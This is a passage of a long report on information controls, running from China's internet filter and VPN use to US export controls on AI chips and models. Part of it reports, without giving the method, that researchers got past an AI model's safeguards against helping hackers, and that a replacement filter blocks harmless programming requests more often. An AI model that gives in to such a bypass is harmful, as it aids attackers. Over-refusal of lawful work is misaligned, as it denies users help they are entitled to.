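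Access alone had little effect. Nearly half of these students never used the tool, and fewer than 5 per cent used it for foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre. With encouragement, average reading of the Times's Chinese edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with the 12.9 minutes a week that American subscribers spend on the newspaper's website. The students kept reading after the quizzes stopped, and about 23 per cent of them paid to keep the tool when the free subscription ended.

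By the end, reading foreign news had also made the students more pessimistic about the economy, lowered their trust in the government by 21 per cent, and made them 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad.

Chen and Yang conclude that most students had stayed away because they underestimated the value of foreign news, not mainly because they were afraid. The quizzes support this conclusion, since they made reading the Times more rewarding but no safer. Chen and Yang also point out that 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the tool to visit pornographic sites, although they knew it recorded their browsing. That is weaker evidence, since students might well have thought politics was the more dangerous subject. The experiment also took place in a milder period. When it began, no Chinese law explicitly covered VPN use, and the authorities had not charged anyone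 just for looking at blocked sites.

The news did not spread far. When one student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a room-mate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. At that rate, a reader with three room-mates would inform about 0.4 of them on average. Chen and Yang could not measure what students told friends outside the room, but they calculated that even giving out many more free VPNs would not inform most students unless something also made them want to look for foreign news.

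### The Instagram block

Blocking a service people already use can lead them to evade the filtering. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing app Instagram in mainland China. In Hobbs and Roberts's sample of Instagram posts tagged with mainland locations, the average number of users a day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it, so 53 per cent had found a way round it. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by the next day four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs.

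Once people had a VPN to view photographs, they could also reach other blocked sites. Downloads of Facebook and Twitter rose, as did views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on Tiananmen Square and on party leaders. People who joined Twitter after the block were discussing the Hong Kong protests about a day later, according to an interview about the study published by the Open Technology Fund, an American funder of anti-censorship tools. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect", which can occur without anger at the censors because people want to keep up a habit.

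"How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information" (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) estimates that about 16 million people evaded China's 2014 block on Instagram. The figure is very rough because it assumes that 5 per cent of Chinese internet users were on Instagram, the share that surveys suggested for Facebook. If the true share was 1 per cent, the number would be about three million. Either way, the block stopped nearly half of the users in the sample.

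A national emergency can also increase demand for VPNs. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the start of the pandemic led people to use VPNs and then to view political material unrelated to the disease.

### Domestic substitutes

Most blocked services have a Chinese alternative, though Instagram was hard to replace. People use Weibo instead of Twitter, WeChat instead of WhatsApp, and Douyin instead of TikTok, its international version. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong and three in South Korea. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of Chinese internet users did not know that foreign sites such as Google were inaccessible.

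Domestic substitutes for foreign services make a VPN less useful, even to people who dislike censorship. One user tried to move the family chat to Signal, an encrypted foreign messenger, but the user's parents did everything else on WeChat. The mother disapproved of censorship, but not enough to bother switching.

The blocks gave Chinese companies a market without their largest foreign competitors, and the companies' success then made the blocks less noticeable. Many people would probably have preferred apps in their own language anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the Chinese companies' lead comes from the blocks.

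### The Geedge leak

In September 2025 activists published about 600 gigabytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese filtering company, and a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It was the largest leak about the Great Firewall so far. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the firewall. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), a group of journalists and researchers, including Amnesty International and the Tor Project, had already spent almost a year studying more than 100,000 of the documents.

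The documents show that filtering is now sold as a product. Geedge's system inspects packets, monitors users in real time, and identifies and blocks VPNs. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that the company supplied Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan. A government that buys such a system can run a filter without China's two decades of experience, although it still needs control over its network operators.

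The system is also spreading inside China. The rights group Human Rights in China reports in *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* that Geedge built separate provincial filters in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. A province can therefore be stricter than the national firewall and check traffic that never reaches the border.

### How many people use a VPN

The leak included weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang, a heavily policed region in north-west China, for the first seven months of 2023. Batke and Edelson (2026) used these reports to make a new estimate in *Behind the Great Firewall*. Earlier estimates vary too widely to be very informative.

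| Period | Estimated share of internet users who evade the filter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1–8 per cent | Chen and Yang |
| 2015 and 2018 | about 30 per cent | Batke and Edelson |
| 2022 | about 3 per cent | Batke and Edelson |
| 2023 (Xinjiang traffic) | low single digits | Batke and Edelson |

Batke and Edelson estimate that the share of people in Xinjiang who use VPNs is probably a low single-digit percentage. On an average day, about 48,000 addresses there connected to Google, the most popular of the foreign services that the reports track. Their data covered two of the three big network companies, so they doubled this figure and rounded it up to 100,000 people, or 0.4 per cent of the population, as a minimum. Their upper limit was the share of all traffic that went to or from foreign countries, which averaged just over 4 per cent. They conclude that the rate in the rest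 of China would still be in single digits even if it were two or three times Xinjiang's.

Neither the 0.4 per cent minimum nor the 4 per cent maximum is firm. Batke and Edelson suspect that most of the connections to Google failed, so 0.4 per cent may not be a true minimum. The 4 per cent is a share of traffic, and if VPN users sent only a tenth of their traffic abroad, it could come from 40 per cent of users. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) adds that people in Xinjiang probably censor themselves far more than people elsewhere in China, which limits how far the findings apply to the rest of the country. Batke and Edelson acknowledge this, and note that the authorities in Xinjiang have punished people severely just for having WhatsApp on their phones.

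The most believable estimate of VPN use is still in the low single digits, because that fits the 2022 estimate and the collapse of services like Lantern. But the apparent fall from 30 per cent to 3 probably exaggerates the crackdown's effect, since many of the older figures came from small samples or online surveys.

### From blocking to punishing

Most people who evade the filter are never punished. Prison terms and very large fines are extremely rare, but the authorities impose them arbitrarily, so the risk is hard to judge, and people who receive them have no effective way to appeal.

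The government became stricter in 2026. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes a campaign from early April involving several departments at once, though it relies on leaked documents and users' reports. According to HRIC, the popular provider LetsVPN adjusted its systems almost every hour for 20 days, then closed its mainland service at the end of April.

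Universities, hospitals and government offices joined in that autumn. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* ("To use it is to break the law", 2026) lists their notices and purchases from September to November. The list comes from posts on X by a well-known government critic, so it probably favours the most striking cases, but much of it reproduces public notices and tenders.

- A college in Yiwu bought a system for 170,000 yuan to look up each account's foreign browsing and build a profile of the user. The system had to recognise visits to the BBC, YouTube and other sites, and at least 200 "airports".
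- A health information centre in Suzhou ordered a device to catch staff using unauthorised VPNs.
- An article that a medical university in Guangxi passed on described a student who had repeatedly evaded the filter and sent screenshots to a dormitory chat group. The student got 12 months' probation and a mark on their permanent record.
- A student in Zhejiang reportedly had to explain visits to the New Zealand and Australian immigration websites, which the student had made without any VPN.

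China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), a weekly digest, describes a shift from blocking access to finding and catching people who get around the blocks. Universities can do this easily because students log in to campus networks under their own names and depend on the university for a degree. Notices warned that a record of evasion could affect scholarships, graduate places and civil service jobs. Soviet employers enforced photocopier rules in a similar way.

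Russia has also been tightening its controls, but it started later than China, when Russians already relied on foreign apps. Some apps used to hide their traffic behind Amazon or Google addresses, so a censor could block them only by blocking those companies too. Both companies ended this in 2018, which some observers attribute to Russian pressure. Russia banned the promotion of VPNs in 2024, and since September 2025 new phones sold there have had to come with Max, a domestic messenger. The government is trying to create in a few years the substitutes that Chinese companies built over two decades.

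### The cost to trade and science

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what the filter costs the Chinese economy. Businesses can avoid its worst effects by using approved VPNs, but the state can watch those connections. GreatFire, which monitors the censorship, found that the unapproved VPNs that still work have become much slower. Foreign internet companies lose access to hundreds of millions of customers, which benefits Chinese companies. The filter sometimes affects people with no connection to China, because messages between, for example, Malaysia and California can pass through Chinese networks.

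Scientists without an approved connection have a harder time. In October 2026 the insurance school of the Central University of Finance and Economics told students not to install a VPN even if they could not find the literature they needed, because "academic legitimacy cannot replace procedural legality". A research institute in Hangzhou warned against using a foreign SIM card for the same purpose. Such rules resemble the Soviet copying procedures, which slowed physicists down even though the state did not object to what they were reading.

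### Why the filter has lasted

The Great Firewall has operated for 23 years, a shorter time than Soviet jamming of foreign radio, which lasted forty years, or English book licensing, which was in force for most of 138. It has remained in place as the internet spread to most of China's population and trade grew for decades. American export controls on encryption did not survive similar changes in the 1990s.

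Starting early helped the state control the internet, because it already owned the gateways when few people were online. By 2014, almost all of China's roughly 610 million internet users had only ever known a filtered connection. A new rule at the gateways also applies to every device at once, however old, while a rule imposed on manufacturers takes full effect only after people replace their existing devices. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to put jamming transmitters near every city it wanted to cover.

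The filter also has few powerful opponents inside the country. Chinese internet companies gain from the absence of Google and Facebook, and foreign firms can get an approved VPN, whereas American software companies fought the encryption rules because they were losing sales. Chinese VPN users also have no option comparable to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the American government over his encryption program.

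China's internet filtering will last only as long as its leaders want it to. Batke and Edelson argue in *VI. The Future of the Locknet* that the Communist Party considers control of information essential to its survival. Soviet leaders stopped jamming foreign radio broadcasts when Gorbachev changed policy, although the equipment still worked, and no Chinese leader has made a similar choice.

Use of foreign services could still grow quickly if the filter failed. In late spring 2023, WhatsApp traffic began getting through on one of Xinjiang's networks, perhaps because of a new tool or a technical change. Within a few weeks the number of users had multiplied many times over, although people in Xinjiang had more to fear from using it than people elsewhere in China.

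## Controls on AI chips and models, 2022–2026

China's government filters the internet at gateways that state companies own. The US government has no such control over the factories that make advanced AI chips, most of which are in Taiwan, but it can restrict who buys the chips because so few companies make them. It has done so since October 2022 to keep China from using the chips to improve its weapons and surveillance. In June 2026 it also applied export controls to two AI models.

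### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip does a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Companies train a leading model on thousands of them, linked together in a data centre, for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make such a chip:

- Design: Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the market. AMD is its main American rival, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.
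- Lithography: the finest patterns on a chip need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier, and it may not sell them to China.
- Manufacture: TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. Samsung and Intel have the only factories that come close.
- Memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

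Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, but data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Large data centres also use so much power that they are hard to hide, and officials can count the chips and measure their speed.

American law applies to chips made in Taiwan because the factories there depend on American tools and software. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require a licence for some foreign goods made with its technology. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces this power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian goods with military uses.

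### Chips designed to pass the limits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, had to distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones. In October 2022 it did so using a performance score and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second.

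Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a lower tier of controls for many chips scoring 2,400 or more. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368.

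| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | halted in April 2025, allowed again that July |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | case-by-case review from January 2026 |

Nvidia designed chips to stay under the new American limits, whereas in the 1990s ordinary desktops had crossed the limits on computers as they became faster. Each design gave Chinese companies a chip they could legally buy while BIS worked on the next rule. One of these chips, the H20, was slow at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running trained ones.

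### Reversals in Washington

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the rule also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to do that many operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

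In April 2025 the new administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. This opened the way for exports of the H200, whose performance score is nearly seven times the H20's.

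Under the licence conditions published in the Federal Register, buyers had to screen their customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

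BIS also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November it suspended the rule for a year (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2026 S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

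### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold computing time to large Chinese technology companies. The chips never entered China. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. This requirement did not stop a company based elsewhere from buying chips and renting them out.

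BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The main changes were:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to Chinese companies. Computing for online shops' and social networks' recommendation systems is exempt.
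- They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries. Data centres, exporters and factories must now investigate who owns their customers. Malaysian or Brazilian companies with no connection to China need a licence too, so the controls also burden buyers the government is not worried about.

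The rule also exposed a dispute inside the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that the White House must have forced the Commerce Department to publish it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce had blocked action on Megaspeed for months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he stepped down in 2026, had lobbied President Trump for looser controls, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help push back against Chinese rivals.

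### How many chips reached China

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from December. That is about 1.1 million chips if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, or 750,000 if each draws 2 kilowatts, which is closer to the newest models. Smugglers could not have carried that many in luggage, so most of the chips probably crossed borders as commercial cargo. This is one firm's estimate, and smugglers have reason to hide the true figure.

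Chinese factories also make AI chips, but Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. At that rate, the smuggled chips would equal roughly four to five years of Huawei's output. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and Huawei has had time to expand since then. Still, the two estimates suggest that controls on chipmaking equipment have limited Chinese production more successfully than controls on finished chips have stopped smuggling. This is plausible because Chinese factories cannot easily replace ASML's machines, while smugglers can hide a crate of chips.

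China's AI models are still not far behind American ones. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the gap at about six months. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios that no other country was close to the United States in building data centres or making chips. Chinese models can still be close to American ones if Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently, rent others abroad and learn from American models.

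Nobody knows how wide the gap would be without the controls. Supporters can argue that Chinese companies would have caught up if they could have bought every chip they wanted. Cremean, a law student at Berkeley, thinks controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when the government runs them well, and may be counterproductive if they hurt American companies and encourage Chinese ones to replace them. The government's changes to the rules make the effect harder to judge, because Chinese buyers could lawfully get the A800, then the H20, and, with a licence, the H200.

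SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train more of their models at home and run them abroad.

### Proposals to track chips after sale

An export licence tells BIS where a chip is supposed to go, but not where it is a year later. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to keep some control over chips that customers already have, though they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable:

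- International register: owners would report every purchase, resale and disposal, and inspectors could compare the records with the chips in a building.
- Limits on networking: makers would build chips that could not be linked in large enough numbers for the biggest training runs. Owners would have nothing to report, but could not expand beyond the limit.
- Remote enforcement: a chip could stop working, or slow down, if its owner broke the rules. Owners would have to accept that somebody else could disable equipment they had paid for.
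- Shared control: several parties would have to approve a risky training run, so an owner could not start one alone.

A register would be good at catching large diversions. Suppose a company has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 registered chips. An inspector who asks to see 50 chips chosen at random has only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding them all (0.9^50). If the company has sold only 100, the chance is about 60 per cent (0.99^50). The inspector would usually miss a diversion of 100 chips, but training a leading model takes thousands. A register would not show what owners were using their chips for.

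A computer in a known place would check a chip's location without an inspector. The chip would hold a secret key that its owner cannot read. The computer would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with the key and send it back. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a computer in Singapore this quickly cannot be in Shanghai, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

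Owners cannot make a distant chip look closer, because no relay can send a signal faster than light. But a poor connection can make a nearby chip look further away, so officials would have to investigate slow replies before treating them as smuggling. The location check fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip. Owners would also have to connect their chips to the internet at least regularly, which some banks and military laboratories would not want to do. The check would reveal a chip's rough location but not what it was computing.

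In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips. It would cover chips already in Chinese data centres only if their makers could add the check through a software update and the owners installed it. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of controlled technology over the internet. It was still pending in Congress in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

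Sastry and colleagues warn that tracking could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and give too much power to whoever ran the system. They recommend exempting small amounts of computing power and ordinary chips. That would spare owners of laptops and games consoles, but would also miss dangerous specialised AI models that need few chips.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defended against cyberattacks. Two days after the release, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards.

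Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also raised concerns. An official told Axios that hours of talks on the morning of 12 June failed to persuade Anthropic. At 1 pm, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.

The order arrived that afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Americans, whom the order did not cover, lost access to Fable that evening.

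### Whether using a model is an export

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence immediately, without publishing a rule. Lawfare notes that BIS had already used such letters to block chip sales to China, but that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

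- The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- BIS's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main legal dispute was whether an export had taken place. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was a service, not an export. Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if Commerce already had the power to control remote access.

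The best argument for the government relies on distillation, in which a company asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access is a little like giving them the model. The Harvard essay replies that under export law, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) is not an export, even though an engineer might be able to work out the source code from it. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because distilling a model may be much easier than recovering source code.

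The geographical scope was harder to defend. The intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered people from everywhere, including America's allies. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and why he had not given public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued five days later. In July Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that such letters did not require their review.

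The November rule on remote access to chips has a firmer legal basis because it controls the shipment of chips to a data centre, which is clearly an export. BIS makes the licence depend on who will use the chips.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the controls four days later. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* lists Anthropic's three commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned only for government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude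 models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so some of the burden on lawful users continued after the order ended.

The order probably prevented little. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at its request, also thought the government had overreacted, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Officials were more worried about what else the underlying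 model could do if somebody found a better way past the safeguards. Tests of the reported technique cannot rule out a better one, but that risk would have justified keeping Fable offline for much longer than 18 days.

The order had more effect on how companies release models. In late June, OpenAI agreed to temporarily limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. A 2 June executive order had already created a voluntary process in which companies could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

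### Models that nobody can withdraw

Lutnick could get Fable withdrawn because users reached it through Anthropic, which could switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch off the copies people have downloaded. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit a second. Eight H200 chips, which fit in one server, have enough memory to run it. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, so chip controls can hinder its developer much more than the people who run copies.

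Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some American companies use them, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models are cheap, and companies can adapt them to their needs.

The US government could bar Chinese models from federal contract work. That would be more practical than a general ban, because officials can write the rule into contracts and check whether contractors comply, but it would not stop other companies from using copies they already have. The June order may have made Chinese models more attractive. Four days after it, Leicht told Axios that they would be a useful back-up for some purposes, since a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where neither the developer nor the American government can switch it off remotely.

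## Controlling makers or controlling owners, and what carries over to AI

Very few factories make AI chips, but a downloaded model can be on anyone's computer. With older technologies, too, governments could watch a few makers or a great many owners. The table compares the main cases, though several of the outcomes are judgements from incomplete evidence.

| Technology | Makers | Devices in use | Control point | Main evasion route | Outcome |
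|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English presses, 1557–1695 | any joiner and smith, but only four lawful type founders from 1637 | 40–60 allowed to the master printers in 1637 | possession and output | hidden presses, books from abroad | restrained established printers; lapsed in 1695 |
| German listening ban, 1939–45 | radio factories | 12.58 million licensed sets | use | listening quietly at home | one to three million people heard the BBC |
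| Soviet jamming, 1948–88 | state factories | 36 million short-wave sets (1974 estimate) | use | listening outside cities or on clear frequencies | about 25 per cent of adults listened weekly in the 1980s |
| Soviet photocopiers, 1950s–1990 | a few state and foreign factories | unknown, nearly all in workplaces | possession and use | bribes, carbon copies | probably kept most political texts off the copiers |
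| Romanian typewriters, 1950–89 | factories at home and abroad | unknown, in offices and homes | possession | a second, hidden machine | probably small; hard to separate from fear of the police |
| Fast computers, 1949–2000s | few for supercomputers, many for small machines | about 60 Cray supercomputers (1984), almost 100,000 PDP-11s (1981) | export | front companies, third countries, clusters | probably lengthened the Soviet lag |
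| Encryption, 1976–2000 | anyone who could program | uncounted copies | export | downloads, printed code | slowed everyday use abroad; largely ended in 2000 |
| Chinese internet filter, since 2003 | many, but state companies run the gateways | about 610 million users (2014) | use | VPNs | probably a low single-digit share of users evade it |
| AI chips, since 2022 | Nvidia designs most, TSMC makes nearly all of those | probably millions, mostly in large data centres | export | smuggling, renting abroad | perhaps 750,000 to 1.1 million restricted chips reached China |

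Controls tended to work better where the state had only a few places to watch, such as copying rooms, internet gateways or the buyers of supercomputers. Fear was also a large part of why controls worked in the Soviet Union and Romania, so the number of places to watch cannot explain every outcome.

### The cost of checking owners and makers

Enforcing a rule on owners takes roughly D × c × h hours of officials' time a year, where D is the number of devices, c is the number of checks a year and h is the hours per check. Enforcing a rule on makers takes S × n × 2,000 hours, where S is the number of sites, n is the number of inspectors at each and 2,000 is the hours in a working year.

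Suppose the police check one million typewriters three times a year, for half an hour each time. That takes 1.5 million hours a year, or 750 full-time officials. Putting five inspectors in each of 20 factories takes 100 people, or 200,000 hours a year. Checking owners therefore takes 7.5 times as much labor.

The difference for the public is larger. If each owner spends three hours on every check, as in the earlier estimate for Romania, owners lose nine million hours a year. If each factory needs 20 employees to deal with the inspectors, makers lose 800,000 hours. Romanian owners also had to apply in writing to keep a typewriter and tell the police within 24 hours if they lost it, according to Pessimists Archive.

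With ten million typewriters, the state would need 7,500 officials to check the owners, while 100 inspectors might still be enough for the factories. Checking every device would take fewer people than stationing inspectors at the factories if there were fewer than about 133,000 devices (200,000 ÷ 1.5), and the sixty supercomputers were well below that number.

AI chips are unusual because one owner may keep tens of thousands of them in a single building. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, the size used to train GPT-4, a leading model that year. Five inspectors at each would be 700 people, slightly fewer than the 750 needed for the typewriters. There are more such buildings now, but the inspectors' work grows with the number of buildings and only slowly with the number of chips.

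### When control of makers fails

Even a rule on makers that is easy to enforce does little if buyers can go to a maker it does not cover. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 companies make each one. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, so fewer governments have to agree. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom can teach American policy on China, predicts that agreement will be harder than it was in the Cold War, because China threatens America's allies less directly than the Soviet Union did and trades with them far more.

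Devices already sold are another problem. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already in customers' hands. Barnett also warns that a small untracked share can still be a large number of chips. If inspectors found 95 per cent of ten million AI chips, the missing 500,000 would be enough for five training runs of 100,000 chips each, although their owners would have to bring them together or find a way to train over long distances.

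Controls on makers can also fail because buyers find a substitute. According to CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, buyers got around the computer speed limits of the 1990s by combining slower chips that needed no licence. With software, buyers can copy the original.

### The case against controls

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that controls meant to keep dangerous AI from spreading would have to become steadily harsher. The techniques for building AI are well known, and they see no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Rivals can match the best models within months, so restricting chips or a few models delays them only briefly. To delay them longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and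 perhaps limit where researchers could work. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat these controls.

The United States scaled back two earlier attempts to control information. It gave up most of its restrictions on encryption. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

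Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Schools, hospitals and power companies could use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and firms that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests better. These measures would help wherever an attack came from, and would not require anyone to ask permission to use a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government has been slow to do such work.

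The historical cases support much of this argument. People got around nearly every control, and law-abiding users bore most of the burden. England eventually gave up its licensing system and the United States relaxed its encryption rules, while China has moved from blocking websites to punishing the people who reach them. Romania is weaker evidence that controls on tools lead to surveillance, because its secret police already existed when the government issued the stricter typewriter decree.

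Controls do not always grow. CoCom's list of embargoed items shrank by almost half between 1952 and 1976, though *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that its restrictions tended to expand. The paper describes how American officials in the late 1970s extended their attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them. American chip controls fit that argument better so far. In four years they went from restricting sales of chips to China to restricting the rental of computing power in other countries.

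Some sceptics expect the limits to reach private users. In *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, the blogger Alec Muffett recalls that export rules once treated games consoles as supercomputers, and he thinks officials will again decide that individuals can have too much computing power.

### The case for controlling compute

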